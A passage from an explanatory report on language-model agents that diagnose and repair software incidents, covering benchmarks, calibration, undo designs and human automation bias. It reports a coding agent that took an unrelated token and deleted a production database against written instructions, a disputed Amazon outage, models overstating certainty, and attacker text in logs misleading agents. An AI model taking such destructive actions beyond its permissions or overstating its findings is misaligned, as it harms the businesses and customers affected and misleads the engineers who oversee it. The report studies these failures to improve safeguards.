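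An explanation can also be correct but incomplete. Senja, Razavi Zadegan and Leitner (2026), in *ARGUS*, built an agent on Claude Sonnet 4.6 and interviewed six on-call engineers at the company that helped them test it. One engineer recalled a real incident in which the agent correctly reported that a job had failed because the system could not fetch a software image. An automatic clean-up rule in the company's Amazon account had deleted the image. The agent had no access to that account, but its report gave no sign that part of the explanation was missing.

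Models also make the opposite mistake of naming the right cause without the evidence for it, as GPT-5 often did in Cloud-OpsBench. *Beyond Fault Localization* (2026) examines 5,000 investigations by agents and reports that agents that found the faulty service often failed to reconstruct how the fault spread between services. In failed investigations, agents more often drifted away from the affected services or retrieved decisive evidence without using it. A prototype that checks for these recurring mistakes improved accuracy by 3.5 to 35.1 percentage points in all fourteen configurations the researchers tested, so at least some of the failures can be corrected without a new model.

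### A test in which "undetermined" can be correct

Most diagnosis benchmarks don't test whether a model recognises when the evidence is insufficient. *Not Until the Evidence Says So* (Bi, Wang and Ma, 2026) tests this with Nautil, a set of 731 investigations in which the evidence is sometimes insufficient. The investigations cover aircraft, rail, shipping and chemical accidents, suspected vehicle defects, and unusual periods in the monitoring data of a large internet company's servers. For the accidents and suspected defects, the model should close the case if the official report shows that investigators established the cause, and leave it open otherwise.

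The model starts with a question, a short brief, a few pieces of evidence and an index of the rest. The index gives only neutral titles, so the model has to request an item to learn what it contains. Half the cases have 115 items or more. In each turn, the model writes down its hypotheses, which of them the latest evidence supports or weakens, and which check would best distinguish between those that remain. It can then request up to 12 items. Within 15 turns, it must either close the case by naming a cause with citations, or leave it open and state what is established and what is missing.

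Bi and colleagues apply three tests to the result:

- Closure accuracy measures how often the model closes cases that it should close and leaves open those that it should leave open. The average of the two rates is the balanced accuracy, so a model that always closes scores only 50%.
- Evidence dependence measures whether the decision follows from the evidence. The researchers remove the items that support the conclusion, and separately remove the same number of other items. A careful model should close less often in the first version.
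- Conclusion and gap quality covers the answer itself. A second language model, acting as judge, checks whether the cause is right, whether the answer presents something as established that the evidence only suggests (overstatement), and whether an open case names the missing evidence.

A model can have the relevant facts and still reach the wrong decision. In one case, a small aircraft failed to climb after take-off and hit trees. A later test found low pressure in one engine cylinder, but nobody had supervised the test, and the maintenance records were unavailable. The official finding was a partial loss of power for undetermined reasons. The untrained model Qwen3.5-9B treated the test as proof of engine failure and closed the case. Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash wrote that the precise reason for the low pressure could not be determined, but also closed the case.

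### What training changed

Bi and colleagues trained Qwen3.5-9B, a small open model, in two stages. First, GPT-6 Sol, a much larger model, read the official analyses and wrote sample investigations, and the researchers trained the small model on 545 of these to produce Nautil-SFT. They then used reinforcement learning to produce Nautil-RLVR. A program gave the model a reward of +1 for the right decision to close or leave open and −1 for the wrong one, with small deductions for format errors.

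The headline results cover 64 cases, of which the models should close 23 and leave 41 open:

| Model | Right cause | Overstated | Right and not overstated | Closed when it should | Left open when it should |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5-9B, untrained | 54% | 97% | 3% | 81% | 19% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 84% | 91% | 9% | 100% | 59% |
| Nautil-SFT | 56% | 35% | 43% | 45% | 94% |
| Nautil-RLVR | 62% | 38% | 36% | 81% | 85% |

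Gemini was the best at finding causes, but it named a cause in 17 of the 41 cases that the official reports left undetermined. Training changed what the small model presented as known, but hardly changed how often it named the right cause.

The evidence-removal test supports this. Nautil-SFT's closure rate was 26 percentage points lower when the researchers removed the grounds for a conclusion than when they removed unrelated items. Gemini's rate was only 7 points lower, and Gemini still closed 93% of cases without the original grounds. The comparison covers just 23 cases, and a model could sometimes have found other sufficient evidence, so the size of the gap is uncertain.

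The training examples that ended with an open case were essential. A version trained without them never left a case open and overstated in 84% of its answers. Instructions alone didn't help much, as the untrained model still overstated 95% of the time when asked to keep the same written list of hypotheses.

However, Nautil-SFT was so cautious that it closed fewer than half of the cases it should have closed. When it left a case open, it named specific missing evidence only 32% of the time, whereas Gemini always did. An on-call engineer gets little from "the cause is unknown" unless she also learns what to check next. Reinforcement learning restored most of the missing closures, but the model's decisions then depended less on the evidence, with the difference in the removal test shrinking from 26 points to 16. Adding a reward for well-written conclusions soon reduced closures to only 17% of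 the cases the model should have closed.

Models rarely admit ignorance, perhaps partly because of how researchers grade them. Bi and colleagues cite an earlier argument that marking answers simply right or wrong encourages guessing. If a correct cause scores one mark and every other answer, including "unknown", scores zero, a guess with a 20% chance of being right scores 0.2 marks on average.

### How far Nautil applies to software

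The 64 headline cases come from transport, chemical-safety and vehicle investigations, and none is a software incident. Investigators in those fields have months to work, and the evidence no longer changes. An on-call engineer can often get a missing measurement within a minute.

The source of a case also largely predicts whether it should be closed. Investigators usually determined the cause in the rail, shipping and chemical cases, and usually didn't in the American aviation and vehicle cases. A rule that closes or leaves open each case based only on its source reaches 83.0% balanced accuracy, compared with 83.3% for Nautil-RLVR. Within each source, where the rule scores 50%, Nautil-RLVR averages 74% and Gemini 77%, so both models do use the evidence. But some sources have only two or three cases that the models should close. The researchers also chose the final version of Nautil-RLVR based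 partly on its results on 22 of the 64 test cases.

The overstatement figures depend heavily on the judge. GPT-6 Sol, the main judge, found overstatement in 91% of Gemini's answers and 35% of Nautil-SFT's. Claude Sonnet 5 judged the same answers and found it in 55% and 11%. The ranking is the same, but "nine answers in ten" is one judge's estimate. On a sample of 50 answers, the two judges agreed about overstatement only half of the time. GPT-6 Sol was also the teacher, so it may favour answers that resemble its own.

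The server cases are no substitute, because no investigator established what had happened in them. GPT-6 Sol labelled them itself, after it was given another diagnostic system's report. When it investigated the test cases again without that report, it closed only 5 of the 39 it had labelled as closed.

A small additional test used 18 planted faults in applications made up of many services, and the evidence was sufficient in every case. Gemini closed 94% of the cases, Nautil-RLVR 7% and Nautil-SFT none. The small models had learned caution from accident reports, and with software faults they almost always declined to decide. A company that wanted a more careful incident agent would probably need to train it on the company's own incidents, including some its engineers never solved.

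### What a confidence score should mean

An agent could attach a probability to its diagnosis instead of choosing between "closed" and "open". The probability is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning that diagnoses given a 90% probability are right about 90% of the time.

Suppose that a company checks 20 of its agent's diagnoses against the postmortems. Ten had a confidence of 90%, and six of those were right. The other ten had a confidence of 60%, and five were right. A common measure, the expected calibration error, takes the gap between confidence and accuracy in each group and weights it by the group's share of the diagnoses:

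error = (10/20) × |0.6 − 0.9| + (10/20) × |0.5 − 0.6| = 0.15 + 0.05 = 0.20

The stated confidence is off by an average of 20 percentage points. Most of that error comes from the group with the higher stated confidence. The other group fell short by one diagnosis out of ten, which could easily be chance.

To be useful, a confidence score needs a low calibration error, but it also has to be high for right diagnoses and low for wrong ones. In the PACE-LM study, GPT-4 named the right cause in 43.4% of incidents. If it had attached a confidence of 43% to every answer, its calibration error would have been close to zero, but engineers would have learned nothing about which answers to trust.

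### Scores for incident diagnosis

PACE-LM was an early attempt to produce such a score. Zhang and colleagues tested it in 2023 on causes proposed by three OpenAI models. It treats the model that proposes the cause as a black box and has GPT-4 assess the proposal. GPT-4 first reads similar past incidents and answers, yes or no, whether they contain enough information to judge the new one. It then uses those incidents to rate the proposed cause. GPT-4 repeats both steps several times, and the system averages the answers from each step into a score. Finally, a conventional program uses 2,000 incidents with known causes to work out what probability to assign to each combination of scores.

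The combined score was well calibrated, but the ratings alone were not, even though the system averaged several of them. When the past incidents contained little relevant information, GPT-4 rated wrong causes too highly and right ones too low. Asking whether there was enough evidence to judge therefore helped more than asking for another opinion. The main weakness of the result is that GPT-4 also decided which causes counted as correct, by comparing them with the recorded ones. The researchers used a separate set of human judgements to choose the cut-off for those labels.

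Self-reported confidence still seems unreliable in newer models. An early version of ARGUS reported its own confidence, but Senja and colleagues found that the numbers were poorly calibrated and varied between runs of the same scenario. They replaced the numbers with a rule based on the share of the agent's queries that succeeded and how many kinds of background material it had found, such as runbooks and past incidents. If every query succeeds and at least two kinds of material are available, the label is "Very High".

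This rule is consistent, but it measures access to data, not the quality of the diagnosis. The researchers tested ARGUS on ten planted faults, and reviewers marked eight diagnoses fully correct and two partly correct. Applying the rule to the published counts gives both partly correct diagnoses a "Very High" rating, although in one the agent had overlooked a reference to a configuration file. The rule would lower three other diagnoses to "High" because some queries had failed, but all three were fully correct. Ten scenarios are too few to judge the rule in general, but there is no reason to expect it to catch an agent that reads complete data and misunderstands it.

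Of the six engineers, two found the label useful and three ignored it or considered it harmful. Several proposed that gaps in the evidence should be able to lower the label, but that nothing should raise it above what the evidence supports. (How people respond to confident answers is a later subject.)

ARGUS also has a more direct defence against stopping early. Before ARGUS accepts a report, a program checks that the agent has gathered the minimum evidence required for that kind of alert. If the alert is about a program that keeps crashing, the agent must have gathered its current state and logs. If anything is missing, the agent has to continue. The check would have stopped the shop's agent from blaming the release without opening the logs, but it can't require evidence that nobody thought to list.

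*TriCalRAG* (2026) applies two established corrections for a model's general preference for one label over another. The labels in that experiment only mark data as anomalous or normal, so a corrected score would help to decide whether something is wrong, but not what caused it.

### When several runs agree

Engineers can run an agent several times, or ask several models, and check whether the answers agree. Agreement is weaker evidence that the answer is right if the runs or models tend to make the same mistakes.

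Suppose there are two possible causes and each run is right 60% of the time. If the runs err independently, three of them agree on the right cause 21.6% of the time (0.6³) and on the wrong one 6.4% of the time (0.4³). A unanimous answer is then right 77% of the time, up from 60% for a single run.

Now suppose that 20 of every 100 incidents contain a misleading signal, like Palcuie's graph, that leads every run to the same wrong cause. On the other 80, each run is right 75% of the time, so a single run is still right on 60 incidents out of 100. Three runs agree on about 55 incidents. They are right on 34 of them, wrong by coincidence on 1 and misled on 20, so a unanimous answer is right 61% of the time. With ten runs, unanimous answers are less common and more likely to be wrong. The runs agree on about 25 incidents, and 20 of those contain the misleading signal.

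These numbers are invented, and few signals would mislead every run, but separate runs do make the same mistakes. Claude gave Palcuie the same wrong explanation every time he asked. In Grafana's test without a system map, the model blamed the heavy queries in most runs, so a majority vote would have chosen the wrong cause. Asking a different company's model may help, but the models were trained on much of the same public text and would all be given the same graph.

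People with similar backgrounds can share errors too. Two reviewers scored the ARGUS reports independently, and in four instances both gave full marks to a report that a practising on-call engineer then marked down. One report recommended a command that searched an Amazon image store for an image that came from elsewhere.

Disagreement between runs is easier to interpret. If three runs name three incompatible causes, at least two are wrong, and the engineer knows she needs more evidence. SREGym's agents never suspected the faulty disk, but they blamed several different causes, which could have served as a warning.

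Agreement between runs means more when they rely on different evidence. One agent could examine the cache's hit rate while another counts the prompts arriving from customers, with neither seeing the other's conclusion. A company could also borrow Nautil's removal test by removing the evidence the agent cited and running the investigation again. If the agent names the same cause with the same confidence, either other evidence supports the diagnosis or the cited evidence never affected it. The engineer would still have to find out which, but she would know not to treat the citations as proof.

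## What happens when a wrong diagnosis is acted on?

The harm from acting on a wrong diagnosis depends mostly on the repair. Rolling back the wrong release usually wastes a few minutes, but a company that deletes the wrong database can lose its data. There is little public evidence about incident agents making wrong repairs on live services. The best-known cases from 2025 and 2026 involve coding tools instead, and most of the details come from companies with a reason to blame someone else. The results on undoing failed repairs come from test systems.

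### How a wrong repair makes an incident worse

Suppose an agent with write access attributes the shop's incident to the database and restarts it at 21:58. Every service that uses the database loses its connections, including those that had been working. When the database comes back, checkout recovers briefly because its old connections are gone, but it soon reaches the cap of 50 connections again and the errors return. The restart has prolonged the outage by several minutes, and the brief recovery makes the wrong diagnosis look right.

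The restart also destroys evidence. Before the restart, the on-call engineer could have listed the open connections and seen that each order held two, but now she has to wait for the failure to build up again. Restarting a program also erases anything it keeps only in memory.

Another wrong repair could add a second fault. If the agent moved the shop to a standby copy of the database that was 30 seconds behind, the orders from those 30 seconds would be missing and checkout would still reach its cap. The symptoms of one fault would then obscure the other from the engineer.

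Even a partly correct diagnosis can prolong an outage. Hochstein's *Quick thoughts on GitHub CTO's post on availability* (2026), a post on his blog Surfing Complexity, discusses a February 2026 outage at the code-hosting company GitHub. GitHub had reduced how long it cached users' settings from 12 hours to 2, which put more load on a database. The responders soon identified that change but took much longer to find out why the load kept rising. The release of a new model, the normal Monday peak and a wave of app updates had all added to the load.

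### Restarts, rollbacks, failovers and deletions

Engineers can compare repairs by how much of the system each one affects and by whether, and how quickly, it can be undone. A failover moves work from a failing machine or region to a standby.

| Repair | Usual reach | Can engineers reverse it? | Likely harm if the diagnosis is wrong |
|---|---|---|---|
| Restart | One service and the requests it is handling | The service returns, but the contents of its memory don't | A short interruption and lost evidence |
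| Rollback | One service and everyone who uses it | Usually, by reinstalling the newer version | A few minutes' delay, and the return of old bugs |
| Failover | A whole database or region | Often, but moving back takes time and recent data may differ | New faults in a set-up that rarely runs |
| Deletion | Everything that depends on the data, sometimes including backups | Only if a separate copy exists | Long or permanent loss |

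The table describes typical cases. A rollback is much riskier if the new version has already changed the format of stored data, because the old version may be unable to read that data. Restarting a service on one of its twenty machines may affect hardly anyone, whereas restarting the only database affects everyone.

Restarting a program doesn't fix a fault that persists after the restart. Hochstein's post on an April 2026 outage at the social network Bluesky describes a program that ran out of ports for its outgoing connections. Linux holds a port for about a minute after a connection closes, even if the program restarts, so the program would have faced the same shortage after a restart. Engineers instead changed it to spread its connections over many local addresses. During the outage, Bluesky wrongly blamed an outside provider on its status page, because an engineer had seen lost network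 traffic that turned out to be unrelated.

GitHub's failovers show that a repair can work as designed and still expose another fault. On 5 March 2026, a failover left a group of data servers unable to accept new data because of an existing configuration error. Engineers had to correct it by hand. Hochstein argues that failovers put systems into modes they seldom run in, where nobody has found the problems yet.

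For deletion, the closest example in Hochstein's posts is a clean-up task at the internet company Cloudflare. In February 2026, the task was supposed to request only the customer address ranges awaiting removal, but a bug in the request made the server return every range, and the task deleted some that were still in use. Full recovery took about six hours. The task was ordinary software, but an agent that deleted the wrong items would cause the same kind of damage.

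### Acting at once or checking first

An engineer with a plausible diagnosis can repair the system immediately or spend a few minutes testing the diagnosis first. Let p be the probability that the diagnosis is right, c the harm the outage does per minute, and t the length in minutes of a check that would expose a wrong diagnosis. Let H be the added harm from a wrong repair, including the time lost before she notices that it failed.

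If she checks first, the outage lasts t minutes longer, which costs c × t whether or not the diagnosis is right. If she acts at once, she pays H only when it is wrong, so the average cost is (1 − p) × H. Acting at once is better only when:

(1 − p) × H < c × t

Suppose a diagnosis has a 70% chance of being right, a shop's outage costs $1,000 a minute, and checking the diagnosis takes 10 minutes. The check costs $10,000, so skipping it saves money on average only if acting on a wrong diagnosis would cost less than $10,000 / 0.3, or about $33,000.

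A wrong rollback would waste about eight minutes, which is how long the shop's rollback took. H is then $8,000 and the average cost of acting is 0.3 × $8,000 = $2,400, well under $10,000, so she should roll back. If the proposed repair were instead to rebuild a database table, and a mistake meant six hours of restoring data, H would be $360,000 and the average cost would be $108,000, so she should check first. She would have to be more than 97% sure of the diagnosis to justify acting without checking.

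The rule's main weakness is that nobody knows p very well. An agent's stated confidence is a poor substitute, since models often sound certain when they are wrong. If an agent reports 90% confidence but is right only 60% of the time, the limit on H appears to be $100,000 when it should be $25,000, so the rule would wrongly allow a repair that could do $50,000 of harm. Benchmark averages aren't much better, because they hide large differences between familiar and unfamiliar failures.

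The value of p doesn't always matter, though. A wrong rollback costs $8,000, less than the $10,000 check, so rolling back without the check is better even if the diagnosis is probably wrong. A rollback that doesn't fix the incident is also evidence that the new release didn't cause it. Engineers therefore need a good estimate of p mainly when a wrong repair could cost more than the check.

The rule also assumes that the check catches every wrong diagnosis. If it catches only half of them, checking is worth half as much and the limit on H doubles to about $67,000. The repair is no safer, but the check now prevents less of the harm. Several other things are missing:

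- The cost of an outage can rise from minute to minute, for example as a queue fills up.
- A wrong repair can destroy evidence, which makes the next diagnosis slower and is hard to price.
- An average hides rare disasters. A company that could not survive losing its data shouldn't accept a 1% chance of it because the average looks affordable.
- A wrong diagnosis sometimes leads to a repair that works, and a right diagnosis can lead to a repair on the wrong target.
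- The engineer may have a third option, such as making a backup first or letting a colleague run the check while she rolls back.

Like a check, an approval gate adds minutes to the outage, so it is most worthwhile for repairs with a large H.

### Stratus and the option to undo

Another way to reduce H is to make repairs reversible. Chen, Pan and colleagues (2025), in *STRATUS*, describe how their agent Stratus, which later took part in SREGym, undoes a failed repair and tries a different one. Stratus divides the work among four agents. The detection and diagnosis agents have read-only access, the mitigation agent can change the system, and the undo agent reverses those changes. One attempt at a repair proceeds as follows:

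1. Stratus records the state of the system and its severity, a weighted sum of the active alerts, the broken service commitments and the unhealthy machines. A complete outage counts as infinitely severe.
2. The mitigation agent runs up to 20 commands. No other agent may change the system in the meantime.
3. Stratus measures the severity again. If it is no higher than before, the changes stay.
4. If the severity has risen or the system has crashed, the undo agent reverses the commands, starting with the latest.

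Stratus then checks whether the alert has cleared, customers' requests succeed and every component is healthy. If any check fails, it can try again, up to nine times.

Chen and colleagues prove a property they call transactional non-regression: after every attempt, whether Stratus keeps it or undoes it, the severity is no higher than at the start. The guarantee doesn't cover the severity during the attempt. In one of their examples, a faulty software image raises the severity from 15 to 24 and then to 30 before the undo agent restores it to 15. The intermediate values, which they call "hidden", are hidden only from the other agents, and customers would experience the worse service.

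The proof assumes that only one agent changes the system at a time, that undo restores the earlier state exactly, and that each attempt has a limited number of commands. It also assumes the system does not change while agents are only reading from it. In a real incident, a fault can spread or traffic can grow while Stratus is working, so the severity might rise even after a perfect undo. An engineer could also change something during an attempt.

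The severity formula can also misjudge a repair. A repair that deletes old orders without setting off an alert would count as harmless, and Stratus would keep it. An unrelated alert could make Stratus undo a good repair, which may have contributed to the drop in its repair rate when Clark and colleagues added noise.

Chen and colleagues tested Stratus in 2025 with GPT-4o, which is now obsolete, on repair problems from ITBench and AIOpsLab, another live test system. They also tested versions without some of its abilities:

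| Version | AIOpsLab problems repaired | ITBench problems repaired |
|---|---|---|
| One attempt only | 2 of 13 (15.4%) | 2 of 18 (11.1%) |
| Retries without undo | 3 of 13 (23.1%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |
| Retries with undo | 9 of 13 (69.2%) | 9 of 18 (50%) |

On AIOpsLab, retrying helped little unless Stratus first undid the failed attempt. The researchers attribute this to failed repairs leaving the system in a worse state, which makes the next repair less likely to work. Undoing failed attempts did not change the score on ITBench, where restarts alone could pass many of the problems. The evidence that undoing makes repairs more successful therefore comes only from the 13 AIOpsLab problems.

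Retrying also takes time. Stratus averaged 13.5 minutes per AIOpsLab problem, while the next best agent using GPT-4o took under four minutes and repaired 46.2% of the problems. At $1,000 a minute, the extra time would cost nearly $10,000 per incident. That is reasonable if the repair would otherwise fail, but not if an engineer could have rolled back in the meantime.

### What undo cannot restore

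Kubernetes stores a description of how the system should look and adjusts the system to match it, so Stratus can easily reverse many changes by restoring the old description. For some other actions, it uses a safer substitute, such as moving a file to backup storage when the agent asks to delete it. It blocks commands it can't reverse, such as deleting a namespace (a named group of Kubernetes resources). It also blocks commands that would open an interactive session and leave the agent waiting. Without these restrictions, 10.5% of the commands it issued with GPT-4o would have hung.

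Chen and colleagues concede that their rules may miss some destructive actions, and that perfect undo isn't practical for everything, including data inside an application and exchanges with outside systems. If a wrong repair makes the shop charge customers twice or send thousands of false order emails, restoring the old configuration won't return the money or recall the emails. The shop can issue refunds and apologies, but these compensate for the harm without undoing it.

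A later design, described in *Rebooting Microreboot* (2026), lets an agent build a repair plan from only seven kinds of recovery action. Before anything runs, a conventional program checks the plan's targets and looks for conflicts. If it rejects the plan, it gives the reason so that the agent can try again. The agent can still choose the wrong permitted action, but it can't invent a more destructive one. *Advancements in Cloud-Native Systems* (2026), a research review, recommends rules that allow engineers to reverse an agent's actions, but notes that the evidence for this and similar practices comes mainly from code repositories and test systems.

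### The deletion of PocketOS's database

On 24 April 2026, a coding agent deleted the production database of PocketOS, which makes software that car rental companies use for bookings and payments. The agent was Cursor, running Claude Opus 4.6. The company's founder, Jer Crane, describes the deletion in *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data*.

The agent was doing a routine task in staging, a separate environment for testing, when it found that some credentials didn't match. It decided to fix this by deleting a storage volume at Railway, the company that hosted PocketOS's systems. It searched for an access token, found one in an unrelated file and sent a single request to delete the volume, which held the production data. Nine seconds later the database was gone, and its backups appeared to be too. Crane had created the token to manage web addresses and says he didn't know it could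 delete anything.

Cursor acted on a wrong belief about what a repair would affect, although it wasn't diagnosing a production incident. Nothing was down, so c was close to zero and waiting would have done almost no harm, while H was enormous. The decision rule would therefore have favoured checking. The agent could have looked up which environment used the volume, or asked.

When Crane later asked the agent to explain itself, it replied that it had guessed the deletion would affect only staging, and listed the instructions it had broken. Crane treats this as a confession. The guess fits the events, but the explanation is text generated after the event, so it is weak evidence of what led to the deletion request. The case shows that written instructions against destructive commands didn't stop the agent from issuing one.

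Railway's account agrees with Crane's on the main events but differs on two points. Crane claims Railway offered no way to limit a token's permissions. Abdelwahab, writing for Railway in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that*, says narrower tokens existed but admits that the process for creating one didn't make the right choice obvious. Crane also wrote that the backups were stored with the data and disappeared with it. According to Abdelwahab, the deletion made them look unavailable, and Railway keeps separate disaster backups elsewhere.

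Crane published his account before Railway recovered the data. Until the recovery, PocketOS ran on a three-month-old backup, and rental companies had customers arriving to collect cars and no record of their bookings. Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports that the recovery took two days. Tom's Hardware reports that the data came back apparently in full.

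Railway's website already gave customers 48 hours to cancel a deletion, but deletions requested by software took effect immediately. Railway has since added the same delay to those requests. This makes a wrong deletion much easier to reverse, whether or not agents become better at choosing targets.

### Amazon's disputed outages

The Financial Times reported that an AI coding tool caused an AWS outage in December 2025. According to The Decoder's summary of the report, Amazon's own tool, Kiro, decided to delete and recreate a customer-facing system, which led to a 13-hour outage.

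Amazon rejects this explanation. It attributes the event to "user error", specifically misconfigured access controls, and says that any developer tool or manual action could have caused the same problem. The event affected only Cost Explorer, a service for tracking spending on AWS, in one of 39 regions. Amazon says no customers contacted it about the interruption. A spokesperson told The Stack that Kiro asks for permission by default, but that the engineer's role had broader permissions than expected.

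These accounts are partly compatible. In its published reply, Amazon calls the interruption brief but doesn't give its length or address the claim that Kiro deleted the system. Both explanations could hold if the agent chose a destructive action and excessive permissions allowed it to go ahead. After the event, Amazon began requiring a second person to review access to production, which would reduce the risk under either explanation.

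A senior Amazon employee told the Financial Times that there had been two recent outages related to AI. Amazon called the claim that a second event affected AWS "entirely false". The Decoder quotes a narrower denial, that the second incident didn't affect a "customer facing AWS service", which doesn't rule out a problem elsewhere in the company.

Another Amazon case is closer to a wrong diagnosis. After several failures of its shopping website in early 2026, Amazon said that one involved an engineer who followed inaccurate advice that an AI tool had drawn from an outdated internal wiki. The advice may not have concerned the cause of an incident, but an on-call engineer could make the same mistake with an agent that reads old runbooks. An approval gate wouldn't necessarily help, since a person was already making the decision.

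The extent of AI's role is disputed here too. Fortune (2026) reports that the Financial Times saw two versions of a document for an internal meeting about the failures. The first listed "GenAI-assisted changes" as a factor in a series of incidents over several months, but that reference was removed before the meeting. Amazon maintains that only one incident involved AI tools and that AI-written code caused none of them.

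### Reproducing the failures

Individual cases don't show how often agents cause damage, because a rate also depends on how many actions went well. This limits Cyera's *Agent-Inflicted Damage*, which counts 188 cases in which AI agents did harm without an attacker. The count also comes from a company that sells security products for AI systems.

Researchers at Texas A&M University rebuilt reported incidents in an offline test system. According to a Japanese summary of their paper by HeadTopics, they built 108 tests and reproduced the original harm in 96, though for some of these they needed older or weaker models or changes to the set-up. The five current models they tested repeated the mistakes at rates of up to about 30%.

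In the 72 cases where an agent did real damage, the most common causes were that the agent acted on the wrong target (23 cases) or had permission to carry out a serious operation without confirmation or a limit (21 cases). Both causes were present in the PocketOS case. Repeating a rule such as "do not change this" in the prompt did not prevent most of the harm.

Attackers played a part in 46 of the tests. Incident agents face a similar risk because outsiders can write text that ends up in logs, such as a customer name or a requested web address, and use it to mislead an agent about the cause of an incident or how to repair it.

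## Do engineers notice when the model is wrong, and will they keep the skill to do so?

A search found no controlled studies of on-call engineers diagnosing incidents with and without a language model, so the evidence is indirect. It comes from nurses, doctors, pilots, security analysts and students running a simulated life-support system. Nurses, doctors and pilots all did worse with wrong advice than with no advice. There is less evidence on whether people lose their skill, and it is mixed.

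The closest work on incidents did not test whether engineers notice when the model is wrong. *Nissist* (An, Yang and colleagues, 2024) describes a Microsoft assistant that suggests repair steps from troubleshooting guides and past incidents. The paper reports that the assistant significantly reduced the time to mitigation in user experiments, but a faster repair doesn't show that engineers would reject a wrong suggestion. The incident owners who rated suggestions for Ahmed and colleagues already knew the cause. A direct test would give some engineers a wrong diagnosis and compare them with engineers who had no assistant. Researchers have run tests like this in other fields.

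### Why people accept a wrong diagnosis

*Complacency and bias in human use of automation* (Parasuraman and Manzey, 2010) reviews the experiments on two related problems, complacency and automation bias. Complacency means paying too little attention to an automated system that usually works. Automation bias leads to errors of commission and omission. In the shop's incident, the on-call engineer would make an error of commission if she restarted the database because the agent identified it as the cause, even though the connection count pointed to checkout. She would make an error of omission if she never looked at the new release because the agent hadn't mentioned it.

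According to the review, complacency appears when several tasks compete for a person's attention. This is normal during an incident, when one engineer may be reading logs, updating customers and answering managers. Complacency affects experts as well as novices, and practice alone doesn't eliminate it. Neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, which also affects teams, so a second engineer on the call may accept the same wrong answer.

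The experiments most like incident diagnosis use a simulated life-support system for a space capsule, described in *Human Performance Consequences of Automated Decision Aids* (Manzey, Reichenbach and Onnasch, 2012). Valves leak or stick and sensors fail, and the participant has to identify the fault and order the right repair while recording carbon dioxide levels every minute. An automated aid proposes a diagnosis, which the participant can usually check by opening two to four readings.

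In two earlier studies of this kind, 21% and 75% of participants followed the aid when its diagnosis was wrong. Most of these participants had not opened all the readings they needed. Manzey and colleagues found evidence of two other causes. Some people discount a reading that contradicts the aid, and others look at the reading without taking it in. So even if a company records which graphs its engineers open before they approve a repair, it can't be sure that they checked the diagnosis.

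Participants who had never seen the aid fail were more likely to rely on it without checking. A failure also changed people's behaviour more than a run of correct answers did. Experience of failure may reduce automation bias without removing it, which would reconcile these findings with the review's conclusion that training can't prevent the bias.

Restricting an agent to read-only access wouldn't remove the bias either. Manzey and colleagues found the bias with an aid that only diagnosed faults, one that also recommended actions, and one that carried them out. In an earlier study they cite, pilots dealing with ice on their aircraft performed worse when an aid gave them a wrong diagnosis than when they had no aid. The harm was greater when the aid also recommended what to do.

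In another experiment on the same simulator, tired students followed a wrong diagnosis less often than rested ones. The aid gave 36 correct diagnoses and then a wrong one. Seven of the 16 students who received the wrong diagnosis during the day followed it, compared with one of the 16 who received it at night, after more than 20 hours awake. The tired students checked more of the readings but became slower at a side task. An engineer woken at three in the morning may not respond the same way, particularly if she has several alerts to deal with and no attention to spare.

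### Nurses with correct and misleading predictions

Dane Morey, Mike Rayo and David Woods of Ohio State University measured how much good and bad AI predictions change people's judgement (*How AI Can Degrade Human Performance in High-Stakes Settings*, AI Frontiers, 2025). The participants were 450 nursing students and 12 licensed nurses, so the results mostly concern people still in training. Each reviewed ten past intensive care cases and rated their concern about the patient. A good rating was high for patients heading for an emergency and low for the others.

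The participants worked under four conditions:

- Without AI.
- With a percentage showing how likely the patient was to need emergency care.
- With notes marking the relevant data in the patient's record.
- With both the percentage and the notes.

Participants performed 53% to 67% better with AI than without it when its predictions were most correct, and 96% to 120% worse when they were most misleading. Performance was measured by how well participants' ratings separated emergencies from other cases. A fall of 100% apparently means that the ratings no longer separated them at all, and a larger fall means that participants were more worried about the non-emergency patients than about the emergencies.

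The nurses could have done better by ignoring the AI. Its predictions were misleading on some cases that they found easy without help, and they got those cases wrong when they saw the predictions. The researchers' later analysis suggests that the nurses couldn't reliably tell good predictions from bad ones. The researchers don't attribute the result to a lack of effort.

Ohio State University's *How AI support can go wrong in safety-critical settings* (2025) reports that performance collapsed when the prediction was wrong, even when the explanatory notes didn't support it. The notes had very little influence compared with the prediction, which appeared as a solid red bar. All participants also saw the patient's vital signs and test results. An incident agent that puts its diagnosis in a headline and the contrary evidence underneath might mislead engineers in the same way.

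### How accurate does the assistant have to be?

The nurse figures make it possible to estimate how often predictions must be good before they improve people's judgement on average. Let g be the gain from a good prediction, h the loss from a bad one, and p the share of predictions that are good. The average effect is:

p × g − (1 − p) × h

This is positive when p × (g + h) is greater than h, so the assistant breaks even at:

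p = h / (g + h)

If a bad prediction does as much harm as a good one does good, the break-even accuracy is 50%. In the nurse experiment, the benefit of a good prediction (g) was between 53 and 67, and the harm from a bad one (h) was between 96 and 120. The break-even accuracy, h / (g + h), was therefore between 96 / (67 + 96) = 59% and 120 / (53 + 120) = 69%. An assistant that was right slightly more than half of the time would have made the participants' judgement worse on average.

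These figures come from the most correct and the most misleading predictions, but most predictions fall between the two. If gains and losses shrink in the same proportion for those predictions, the break-even accuracy stays the same; otherwise it could rise or fall. The formula also counts all errors as equally harmful, although a wrong rollback usually does far less harm than a wrong deletion.

An agent could also pass the break-even point overall and still make hard incidents worse. In the SREGym test, Claude Code diagnosed about 78% of the familiar failures and 38.5% of the new kinds. If engineers responded to its diagnoses as the nurses responded to predictions, with g at 60 and h at 108 (the middle of each range), they would do about 23% better on familiar failures and 43% worse on the new kinds. Nobody knows whether engineers would respond this way.

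A more accurate model doesn't necessarily solve the problem, because people may check it less. Harvard's D3 institute describes an experiment by Dell'Acqua in which recruiters reviewed job applications with AI of different quality. Recruiters with visibly weaker AI spent longer on each application and verified the AI's claims, and their own performance improved. Those with better AI worked faster and delegated more to it.

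Engineers could miss more errors with a more accurate incident agent if they trust it more. Suppose, using invented numbers, that an agent is wrong in 40 of 100 incidents and a wary engineer catches 30 of the errors, missing 10. A better agent is wrong in only 15, but she trusts it and catches 3, missing 12. The better agent would still save time on the incidents it diagnoses correctly.

### When the assistant withholds its answer

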